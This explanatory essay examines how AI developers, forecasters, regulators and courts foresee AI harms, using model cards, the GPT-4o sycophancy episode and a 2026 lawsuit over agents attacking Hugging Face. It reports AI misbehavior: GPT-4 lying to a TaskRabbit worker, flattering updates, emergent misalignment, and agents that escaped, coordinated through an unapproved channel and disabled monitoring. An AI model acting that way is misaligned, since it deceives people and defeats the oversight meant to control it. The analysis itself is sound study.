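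METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. For ten of the original programmers, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less. But METR (2026) calls the data unreliable in its February update. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It believes the true speedup is probably larger than measured.

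These figures don't make the earlier forecasts correct, because those forecasts were about the tools of February to June 2025. Someone who uses the figures to say that the experts were right about AI and programmers is judging the forecasts by results from a later period without saying so.

METR (2026) also published a survey in May in which respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. If METR checks this prediction by repeating the survey, it will learn only whether people predicted their own later opinion. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group examined, perhaps because they knew how inaccurate the programmers' impressions had been in the first trial.

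### Predicting a large model from small ones

Developers can make predictions of another kind, about a model they haven't finished training. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, describes two. The first concerned the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI trained much smaller models in the same way and fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is the amount of computation used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however large the model became. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training started, without looking at partial results, and the final loss was very close to it.

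The second prediction was about HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. For this, OpenAI used models with up to a thousandth of the computation and assumed that

−average of log(pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ,

where the pass rate is how often a model solves a given problem. Suppose the left side halves with every tenfold increase in computation, from 4 to 2 to 1 to 0.5. With natural logarithms, the typical pass rate then goes from 2 percent to 14, 37 and 61. Someone looking only at pass rates might think the ability had appeared suddenly, although the quantity in the formula changed at a steady pace. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps in ability come from scoring methods that give no credit for partial progress.

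OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reported very accurate predictions for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate ones for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI says it registered these predictions before training finished. Outsiders first saw them alongside the results, so they have to trust the company about when it made them and whether it made others that failed.

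The report also gives a case in which the trend was misleading. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and its outcome, and has to say whether taking the bet was a good decision given the odds beforehand. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, apparently because they judged the decision by its outcome. GPT-4 got nearly every question right, although extrapolating from the earlier models would have led people to expect it to fail.

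Extrapolation can be just as unreliable for behavior. In the emergent misalignment experiments, GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, showed no misalignment after training on insecure code unless the researchers asked it for code. A developer who had tested only that model would probably have concluded that the data was harmless. Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand why secretly giving someone flawed code is wrong. Other narrow datasets do make weaker models misaligned.

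In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether forecasters could do better by reading the training data. They built a set of more than 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, including deception and flattery. For each question, forecasters estimate the probability that training a given model on a given dataset will clearly increase one kind of misbehavior, by more than harmless training would. The final test used 426 questions about the five strongest models and about datasets that the forecasting system hadn't seen.

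AI models that read a sample of the data and gave a probability did poorly. In comparisons between a case where the misbehavior increased and one where it didn't, the best of these models gave the first a higher probability 65 percent of the time, while guessing would do so 50 percent of the time. Models that forecast the effects of training on themselves did so only 45 percent of the time.

A more elaborate system reached 80 percent. An AI auditor rates how coherently the dataset pushes toward a specific misbehavior and how broadly it pushes toward misbehavior in general. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often that misbehavior increased in past training runs and how prone the model already is to it. The system also did better than AI models that had been told how weaker models turned out after training on the same data.

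The system's average Brier score was 0.134. Misbehavior increased in about 22 percent of the test cases, so someone who knew this and always answered 22 percent would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The system did better than that baseline, but not by a wide margin. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four pieces of information without the formula, ranked the cases almost as well but scored 0.206, which is worse than the baseline.

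These forecasts predict a model's choices on multiple-choice questions, which may differ from its behavior in open conversation. When Chen and colleagues used the system to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data, models usually gave fewer misaligned answers on the multiple-choice test, but the benefit was unclear in longer simulated conversations. Someone must also name the misbehavior before the system can predict it, so it couldn't have warned Betley's group about an effect that nobody had listed. Chen and colleagues propose having the system predict whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, and testing this by leaving some kinds of misbehavior out of the system's training and checking whether it still flags the datasets that cause them.

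## Risk lists in model cards and system cards

Developers themselves name many possible misbehaviors in the model cards and system cards they release with a model. A system card also covers the product around the model, such as usage policies and monitoring for abuse. A card's risk list consists of the possible harms and misbehaviors described in it.

Risk lists have two strengths as evidence of foresight. The developer wrote them, so it knew about the listed risks, and many entries describe behaviors that forecasting contests rarely cover, such as making up facts or flattering users. But the entries almost never include probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the developer thought a given harm was nearly certain or very unlikely.

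### Scoring a list without probabilities

Even without probabilities, an auditor can count entries and outcomes. Two shares are useful:

coverage = (listed harms that occurred) / (all harms that occurred)

hit rate = (listed harms that occurred) / (all listed harms)

Suppose an auditor writes a catalog of 200 possible harms before looking at any outcomes, and 10 of them later occur. Developer A lists all 200. Developer B lists 20, and 8 of those occur. The table also includes a list of 20 harms drawn at random.

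| List | Harms listed | Listed harms that occurred | Coverage | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 200 | 10 | 100% | 5% |
| Developer B | 20 | 8 | 80% | 40% |
| Random draw | 20 | 1 on average | 10% | 5% |

Developer A has perfect coverage, but its list doesn't help readers judge which harms are more likely. Five percent of the harms on A's list occurred, the same share as in the whole catalog, so finding a harm there gives a reader no reason to worry about it more. Finding a harm on B's list raises its estimated probability from 5 to 40 percent. Dividing a list's hit rate by the share of all catalog harms that occurred measures this difference. The result is 8 for B and 1 for both A and the random draw.

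The hit rate also has a loophole. A developer can write a single entry, "the model may cause harm", and the list will have 100 percent coverage and a 100 percent hit rate as soon as anything goes wrong. The auditor can close the loophole by replacing each entry with every catalog harm it fits. The vague entry then counts as 200 harms and scores as badly as A's list. This measures how specific an entry is, but it only works if the auditor decides what each entry fits before checking what happened.

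The comparison between developers depends on the catalog. If it divides fraud into thirty kinds and bias into three, a developer who thought hard about bias will look worse than one who thought hard about fraud. The catalog will also omit some harms because the auditor didn't think of them. When one of these occurs, the auditor has to add it and check whether any developer had listed it.

A low hit rate isn't necessarily a fault. A developer who sees a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe should list it, even though it will almost certainly never count as a hit. The two shares measure how useful a list is for predicting what will happen, and a list that scores poorly on them can still contain useful warnings.

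### Half a million model cards

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers list with harms that occurred. In July 2024, the researchers downloaded all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. They found such sections in 64,116 cards, or 14 percent. In 52,983 of these, the section contained only the site's template text asking for details of the risks. Only 9,668 cards, about 2 percent of the total, had any real content about risk.

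Much of that content was copied. After removing exact duplicates, the researchers had 2,672 cards with unique risk sections. They used GPT-4o to extract the separate risks, checked its output, and merged similar entries by hand, which left 2,863 distinct risks.

They then sorted the risks into seven categories and compared them with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository contains 967 risks that researchers named in 43 earlier frameworks. By January 2025, the AI Incident Database had 869 incidents drawn from news reports.

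| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about the two remaining categories. Bias and toxic content made up 44 percent of the risks they listed and 27 percent of recorded incidents, while technical failures and limitations made up 37 percent of the risks and 24 percent of the incidents. So developers' main concerns corresponded to about half of the recorded incidents.

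Malicious use was the category in which the share of incidents most exceeded the developers' share. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15 percent of incidents, more than the developers' share for all malicious use. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars.

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers paid too little attention to fraud and manipulation. The evidence is good for developers but much weaker for researchers. Malicious use accounts for 17 percent of the researchers' risks, which is not far below its 22 percent share of incidents. Even that gap may exist partly because people sorted the researchers' risks, whereas GPT-4o sorted the incidents. When the team tested GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, it classified 32 risks as malicious use that people had put in other categories. If GPT-4o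 had sorted both collections, the researchers' share could have been as high as about 20 percent.

For this comparison, the team calculated the developers' percentages from all 37,401 mentions of risks in the cards, including copies. A paragraph that a thousand developers pasted into their cards counts a thousand times, so the percentages partly measure which text developers copy most. Frequent mentions of one risk also lower the percentages for all the others. If every developer mentioned fraud once and bias ten times, fraud would look neglected even though nobody had overlooked it.

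Comparing warnings with news reports also underrates some of them, because news outlets are more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a slow increase in inequality. The gap between the researchers' 18 percent for social, economic and environmental harm and the 4 percent of incidents is therefore not evidence that these warnings were false alarms. Rao and colleagues make the same point and describe the researchers' attention to such harms as forward-looking.

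The study's main limitation for claims of foresight is that it compares categories in aggregate and does not follow any model's card to that model's later incidents. The incidents include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and an image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll. A developer on Hugging Face could hardly have listed either as a risk of their own model. The data show where developers focused their attention, but they can't be used to calculate coverage or a hit rate, or to tell whether any developer foresaw what their model would do.

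The entries vary widely in how specific they are. Some cards list risks such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", which would fit almost any failure of almost any model. Others mention trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) or a bias toward female anime characters. Rao and colleagues describe a text-to-video model whose card lists the risk "outputs realistic faces". After a deepfake scam, someone could say that the developer had foreseen it, but the same words would fit a fake political speech, a fake dating profile or a harmless film.

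### Preparing for the wrong misuse

Following one AI company over time avoids comparing unrelated models and incidents. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews nearly two years of outside developers' access to GPT-3, a language model the company opened to them in June 2020.

OpenAI initially designed its rules and its methods of detecting abuse mainly to address two kinds of misuse, which were using GPT-3 to write misleading political content and using Codex, its programming model, to write malware. It then caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 in many other ways, such as writing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

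OpenAI wrote that it had either not anticipated these uses or had anticipated them but not expected them to be so common. A check of foresight must distinguish these two cases, but the review doesn't sort its examples between them. A list from 2020 with a rough expected frequency for each kind of misuse would have made it possible to do so.

A footnote in the review describes a subtler error. OpenAI had limited the length of the text GPT-3 could produce, because people in earlier influence campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. When it tried out longer texts with a small number of customers, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts that spread or promote misleading content could be the greater danger. OpenAI had expected influence operations but was wrong about how they would use the model, so its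 precaution didn't help much. An auditor who checks only whether "influence operations" was on the list would miss this error and give OpenAI credit for foresight.

The review is OpenAI's own recollection, so it should be read with some caution. OpenAI admits an error in it, which usually makes a statement more believable. But the review also supports OpenAI's general argument that companies learn about risks best by releasing models in stages, so the company had a reason to stress how much the release had taught it.

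### The GPT-4 card and later events

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* had a much longer list, based on tests by more than 50 outside experts. It covers twelve risk areas, including made-up facts, privacy and economic effects. OpenAI (2023) described them in the accompanying technical report as some of the risks "we foresee". The card includes a warning that it isn't comprehensive.

Four of its entries can be compared with events that have come up already or that OpenAI later described:

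| Entry in the 2023 card | Later event | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, or repeating a user's preferred answer | A GPT-4o update that flattered users, April 2025 | Close, but in a later model |
| Overreliance | People asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice | Partial |
| Risky emergent behaviors | The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Broad, and in much later models |
| Interactions with other systems | Some 700 agents working together in that attack | Only on a generous reading |

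Sycophancy appears in a footnote rather than as one of the twelve areas, with the added remark that the tendency "can worsen with scale". An auditor who counts only the headings would conclude that OpenAI had missed it, even though OpenAI had named it in the footnote two years ahead. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance what counts as an entry. The placement also suggests, though only roughly, how important OpenAI considered the problem at the time.

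OpenAI's section on overreliance is mainly about people who trust a model too much, miss its mistakes and lose skills of their own. Turning to a chatbot for emotional support is a different kind of dependence. OpenAI also gave more specific advice in that section, urging companies that build on its models to consider how changes in a model's style, tone or perceived personality might affect users. In April 2025, OpenAI itself made a change of this kind, with bad results.

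OpenAI's discussion of risky emergent behaviors covered models that seek power or pursue goals nobody had concretely specified. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and found them ineffective at these tasks. In one exercise, the model tried to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

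The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 acted in ways nobody had told them to. Whether this counts as a hit for the GPT-4 system card depends on what its risk list covers. If the list covers only GPT-4, the attack is irrelevant, because much later models carried it out. If it covers AI in general, OpenAI named a broad class of behavior three years before a serious instance of it. An auditor who switches between these readings from one entry to the next can make almost any card seem to have predicted what happened.

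OpenAI also wrote about harmful feedback loops between AI systems and mentioned collusion between algorithms. But its worked example was several banks that all rely on GPT-4 and so make the same mistakes at the same time. A careful reader would still have been surprised to learn that hundreds of agents had used an unapproved channel to plan a break-in.

The card contains almost nothing about how likely any of this was. In the section on weapons, OpenAI notes that it didn't ask its testers to assess the probability that someone would use the model to develop a weapon. They found that GPT-4 could shorten some research by several hours, which is a finding about capability.

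OpenAI did consult forecasters about the risk that releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race between AI companies and lower safety standards. It recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how different release plans would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would each reduce it. OpenAI published the direction of these forecasts but no numbers. Even numerical forecasts would be hard to score, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a plan the company didn't follow.

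### Emotional reliance and the flattery episode

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) discusses emotional reliance, the risk that users become attached to a model and depend on it. In early tests, people used language that might indicate a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks seemed harmless but that the effects over longer periods needed investigation. It warned that people might form social relationships with the model and need other people less, which could help lonely users but harm healthy relationships. It promised to study the matter further.

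Another entry in the same card got far more attention. Testers found that in rare cases GPT-4o, which can speak, would start imitating the user's voice. In one recording, the model shouts "No!" and continues in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI trained the model to use only approved voices and added a separate program that checks the voice as the model speaks and stops the output if it doesn't match. In the company's own tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation.

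Voice imitation is easy to test for because a program can compare two recordings, while attachment is harder to test for because it develops over weeks. This may largely explain why the two risks are treated differently, but it also means that the length or prominence of an entry is a poor guide to whether anyone was prepared for the harm.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also confirmed people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

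The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up and penalized it for those marked with a thumbs-down. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was especially weak evidence because people tend to enjoy flattery, so their liking the answers can't show that flattery is absent.

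OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". It was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but none of this had become part of its pre-release checks, which did not measure sycophancy.

| Behavior | Named beforehand | Tested before release | Acted on before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a user's voice | 2024 card | Yes, with measured results | Yes, OpenAI blocked it |
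| Emotional reliance | 2024 card | Testers noticed signs, but there was no release test | Only a promise of further study |
| Flattery | 2023 card, in a footnote, and internal discussions | No release test | No specific check in the release process |

Only the weakest of the four senses of "foreseen" clearly applies to the flattery episode, because OpenAI had named the behavior. There is no sign that OpenAI had given the behavior a probability. It didn't expect the behavior from this update, which it had thought would be fairly subtle, and it had no release test for it. The statement about internal discussions is a recollection, but the footnote in the GPT-4 card predates the episode and confirms that the company was aware of the behavior.

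OpenAI also says in its review that it can't predict every issue. That is true, but it describes this case poorly, because the company knew about the behavior and lacked a way to notice that it had become worse.

The passage on emotional reliance matches the episode only loosely. It concerns what users might come to feel, mostly because of the model's humanlike voice, whereas the update made the model's replies more flattering. OpenAI does list emotional over-reliance among the dangers of a flattering model, but someone who had prepared for everything in the passage could still have missed the flattery.

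OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. The 2024 card shows that OpenAI had already noticed signs of attachment by then. Both statements can be true, because a company can know that something happens and be wrong about how often.

The April 2025 version of GPT-4o also differed from the one that testers had examined for the system card in the summer of 2024. OpenAI publishes system cards for big new launches, and it had released five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch. After the episode, OpenAI promised to describe known limitations when it announces smaller updates and to let behavioral problems block a release even if the metrics look good. An auditor could use those descriptions to compare each version with the warnings that came with it.

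### When an entry isn't a prediction

A risk list is a recorded prior prediction only if the developer wrote it before knowing the result, and the date on a card doesn't guarantee this. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but its card is dated August 8. By then the company had seen almost three months of public use, so the card can't prove that OpenAI anticipated something users did in June. The entries about voice are an exception, because the card appeared before that feature's wide release, when only a limited group had access to it.

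Companies also edit cards after publishing them. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4 System Card by OpenAI*, quotes the GPT-4 card and dates it to March 15, 2023. But a copy on OpenAI's website has a passage about users getting around GPT-4's refusals by writing in Morse code, so that it would produce pictures with DALL·E 3. OpenAI released DALL·E 3 and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* in October 2023, so someone must have added the passage at least half a year after the GPT-4 card first appeared, though the card's title doesn't show this. It would be wrong to cite the passage as a warning from March 2023, so an auditor should look for a version with a fixed date. For GPT-4o, OpenAI deposited such a version in a public archive on October 25, 2024.

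Even a card written before a model's release can consist largely of observations. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested it for months, so by March 2023 it knew that the model made things up, and listing this as a "risk" took no foresight. Listing GPT-4o's voice imitation took none either, because testers had already heard it. In such cases, the only predictions are that the behavior will continue after release or that it will do harm. An auditor can mark each entry as observed or anticipated. The passage on emotional reliance contains both an observation and a prediction, because testers had seen the affectionate remarks, but the effect on people's relationships was a guess.

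Copied risk entries, like copied forecasts, can look like a consensus. The copying often has a good reason. Rao and colleagues explain some of the repeated text by noting that many models on Hugging Face are adapted from a few large ones and probably inherit their faults. But only the original author gets credit for thinking of the risk.

Automation makes authorship even harder to establish. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that drafts a risk report for a model from the cards of other models and from 649 past incidents. In a test with 50 developers, 74 percent preferred these reports to ordinary model cards for judging whether to use a model in hiring. The reports may well be better for readers, but they are worse evidence of foresight, because the entries describe things that other people had already thought of or that had already happened, and the developer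 may have approved the list without reading it closely.

As with other warnings, a listed harm isn't a false alarm if the developer prevented it. If nobody ever complains that GPT-4o has imitated their voice, that's probably because a program blocks it from doing so. An audit that counted prevented harms as false alarms would favor developers who leave their listed problems unfixed over those who fix them.

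If every entry the developer acted on were excused, a developer could claim to have prevented harms that were never going to happen. Comparing the model with and without the safeguard helps to test such a claim. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI printed answers from an early version beside answers from the released one. For example, the early version explained how to find unlicensed guns for sale, and the released version refused. This is evidence that the danger was real and that training reduced it. OpenAI says it picked the examples to illustrate particular problems, so they don't show how often the early version gave such answers. It also reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5, but these are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguards.

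### Rules that require an estimate

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It adds further duties for the most capable models, which may pose "systemic risk", roughly meaning harm on a very large scale. A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how companies can fulfill these duties. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, a company that follows the Code has to assess the probability and severity of every systemic risk it identifies, rather than only list the risks.

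Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company can estimate a risk with a number, use a rating such as "moderate", or place the risk on a grid of likelihood and impact. Verbal ratings are better than nothing, but as with the ratings in the emergent misalignment survey, people can argue afterward about what they meant. A company could prevent this by publishing a table of what each rating means in percentages.

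The Code also leads companies to make forecasts with dates. METR (2025) wrote a template for the safety framework that the Code requires, with a section for estimates of when a company's models will reach higher levels of risk. These estimates are similar to answers to the AI Digest survey's questions about OpenAI's risk levels, except that they come from the developer. The estimates mostly concern capability.

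Following the Code is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the law. It also states that the law's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement due a year later. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a company can withdraw its signature at any time. An auditor should therefore check whether the company was still a signatory when it released the model.

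An estimate is only useful for checking foresight if someone also records what happened. The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives as 2 days for some kinds and 15 for others. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Commission's AI Office met with signatories in July 2026 to discuss how information about models' real-world use and behavior could complement pre-release tests. If regulators keep both the estimates and the incident reports, they will be able to compare the risks a company named for a model with what the model later did, which Rao and colleagues couldn't do.

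Even this won't reveal much about the gravest risks for a long time. Suppose companies estimate a 5 percent chance for each of 40 independent harms. If the estimates are right, about two of the harms should occur, but there is a 13 percent chance that none will. If the estimates are 1 in 1,000 instead, the chance of none is 96 percent, so seeing no harms would barely help distinguish careful estimates from careless ones. Frequent behaviors are much easier to check. A company could predict how often an updated model will endorse a user's bad plan in a fixed set of test conversations, then measure it after release. The Code doesn't clearly require such a prediction, because its estimates concern systemic risks, and a chatbot's flattery may not count as a systemic risk.

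## Foreseeability in lawsuits over AI incidents

A risk list can become evidence in a lawsuit over an AI incident. Courts ask what a party *should* have anticipated, so "foreseeable" in court differs from the four senses of "foreseen" set out at the start. A company may have to pay for an event it never thought of, or one it considered unlikely.

### What a reasonable party should have anticipated

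Negligence law requires people and companies to compensate those they harm through carelessness. In the United States, the injured party must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. Courts are supposed to judge the breach by what the defendant knew or should have known before the harm. Roughly, a harm was foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognized the risk.

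A harm can be foreseeable even if nobody predicted it. A shop that leaves water on its floor can't defend itself by showing that no one had forecast a fall. A prediction also doesn't make an event foreseeable if a reasonable company would have had no reason to take it seriously. Myk's story had the right day for the Riemann proof, but it was too fanciful for anyone to act on.

The harm doesn't have to be probable either. Courts and legal scholars often describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant who skipped a precaution was careless if

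B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose that monitoring an AI test would cost $5 million and would prevent an escape that could do $500 million of damage. The company should then pay for the monitoring if the chance of an escape is above 1 percent. A forecaster who put the chance at 2 percent would be very surprised by an escape, but a company that had skipped the monitoring could still be negligent.

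Courts also tend to match events to risks more loosely than forecasters do. *Petition of Kinsman Transit Co.* (1964) concerned a ship that broke loose on the Buffalo River, hit a second ship, and drifted with it into a drawbridge that nobody had raised in time. The wreckage and ice dammed the river and flooded the land upstream. The appeals court held the ship's owner, the dock operator and the city liable, even though nobody could have foreseen that exact chain of events, because their carelessness had risked damage of that general kind. By this standard, Cotra's mistakes about how many agents attacked Hugging Face and what most of them were trying to do would matter little. A court would care more about whether a reasonable developer would have recognized that agents might escape and damage someone else's systems.

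### How a company's own warning can count against it

A company's dated warning shows that it knew about a risk. The company can then no longer argue that it could not have anticipated the risk, and the dispute moves to whether it did enough. A company that warns of a risk and does nothing about it can therefore look worse in court than one that never mentioned it.

This gives companies a reason to write less or more vaguely. An entry such as "the model may behave unexpectedly" reveals little about what the company knew. Writing down a numerical estimate is especially risky, because a lawyer can use a recorded "3 percent" as the probability in Hand's formula.

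Not writing predictions down gives a company only limited protection, however. Courts ask what a reasonable developer would have known, so a plaintiff can rely on other people's research and on rivals' reports. Plaintiffs can also demand internal emails and test results, which may contain the same warning in blunter words. A company can be liable for failing to warn users about a known danger. A written estimate can help the defense if the company gave reasons for it and chose precautions that fit it.

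Nobody has shown that lawsuits are making risk lists less candid. Model cards almost never contain probabilities, as one would expect if companies feared being sued. But the GPT-4 card already lacked them in 2023, before the current wave of suits, so the omission probably has other causes too.

In California and federal courts, a plaintiff can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless, since companies might otherwise put off repairs. Extending this rule to warnings written before an accident would be hard to justify, because a company could then ignore its own warnings without legal consequences.

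### The flood experiment

Jurors learn about the harm before they judge whether it was foreseeable, so hindsight bias can affect them as it affected Fischhoff and Beyth's students. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* with a story based loosely on the Kinsman case.

Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates each heard one of three versions of a half-hour recording with slides. In the first, a city planning committee was deciding whether to pay an operator to watch a new drawbridge in winter and raise it if the river threatened to flood. The second was a trial set after the city had decided against hiring the operator. Ice and a loose barge had blocked the river during the first winter, and a flooded bakery was suing. The third was the same trial, but the judge also warned participants about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. The same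 actors gave practically identical testimony in all three.

The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. By Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent. The instructions stated this cutoff. Participants in the trial versions had to use only the information available when the city decided.

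| Version | Judged that the city should take, or should have taken, the precaution |
|---|---|
| Before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| After the flood, with the warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Across the two trial groups, who knew about the flood, 57 percent found the city negligent for a choice that three-quarters of the first group had considered right.

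The size of the effect is uncertain, with a rough 95 percent interval for the difference of 11 to 54 percentage points. A hindsight effect of average size, 0.39 standard deviations, would raise the 24 percent to only about 38 percent. Either the trial setting made the bias stronger or the small sample exaggerated it. The groups were too small to show that the judge's warning was useless, though there is no sign that it helped.

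Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the first group may have been wrong, because people may underestimate dangers that haven't yet occurred. The evidence in the story makes this less likely. The river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the previous 60 years, or about 8 percent, and a flood would also have required something to jam under the bridge. The chance of a flood was therefore probably below 10 percent, although the witnesses disagreed about how often boats broke loose.

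Some of the shift could also be reasonable learning, as in Fischhoff and Beyth's urn example. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly chance of a flood is either 5 or 15 percent and favors the lower figure by 60 to 40, for an average estimate of 9 percent. After a flood in the first winter, the odds become 2 to 1 for the higher figure and the average rises to almost 12 percent, above the cutoff. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticizes courts for not systematically considering whether an outcome is evidence of its earlier probability. But the experiment's instructions ruled out this kind of learning, since the city couldn't have learned from a flood that hadn't happened yet.

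Trials also encourage people to assign blame. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias, the tendency to assume that people who cause accidents have been careless. Among participants who reached the same decision, probability estimates hardly differed between those judging before the flood and those judging after it. Participants who favored the precaution gave average estimates of about 16 percent before the flood and 18 percent after it. Some may have first decided who was responsible and then chosen a probability above or below 10 percent to match.

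One exhibit in the experiment, a memo from the city's disaster commission, resembled a risk list. It named several hazards of the bridge, including flooding, and recommended that the city consider hiring an operator. Most participants who didn't know about the flood still decided against the operator. Because every participant received the memo, the experiment can't show how much it contributed to the verdicts. A jury in an AI case could likewise read a brief entry in a system card as a clear warning, although most readers would have passed over it before the incident.

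The participants in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment were students who didn't deliberate as a jury would, and the trial groups received no instructions about the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that most civil cases settle, so individual lawyers and clients often decide what a claim is worth, and that hindsight bias has appeared in many kinds of people. Since telling jurors to beware of hindsight apparently isn't enough, lawyers could show them forecasts from people who didn't know the outcome. Such forecasts exist for some AI incidents, but the experiment didn't test whether showing them to jurors helps.

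### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that July. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, this was the first suit by a state over AI cyberattacks of this kind.

California calls the attack foreseeable, but it is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance rather than negligence. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance is a harm to a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that no court has ruled on either claim. In California, judges rather than juries decide unfair competition claims, so the flood experiment applies less directly to them. Some evidence suggests that judges are less prone to hindsight bias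 than jurors, but nothing suggests that they are immune.

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and didn't behave predictably, yet tested them without the safeguards it uses in public products. The state's more specific evidence varies in how much it could prove about foresight:

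| What California cites | Did it come before the attack? | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, over nearly a decade | Yes | OpenAI knew what damage such attacks could do |
| Signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped | Yes | OpenAI had reason to expect more escapes |
| More than 80 losses of control during testing | Only those before July count | How often agents had already misbehaved |
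| Agents that disabled monitoring, which OpenAI reported in October | No | How dangerous testing is now |

The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI itself, and IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An early incident counts as prior knowledge only if OpenAI had discovered it by July. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also mentions a November research paper on the difficulty of supervising capable models. That paper and the October report can't show what OpenAI foresaw in July, but they may help California argue that a court should order changes.

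OpenAI's published warnings before the attack were mostly about capability and human attackers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) describes malicious actors using AI to attack on a larger scale and with less skill. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags ‘High’ Cyber Risk as State AGs Warn Industry* covers an earlier warning about OpenAI's next models. OpenAI had come closer to naming the behavior in its 2023 GPT-4 card, but the entry, on models that pursue goals nobody had specified, was very broad.

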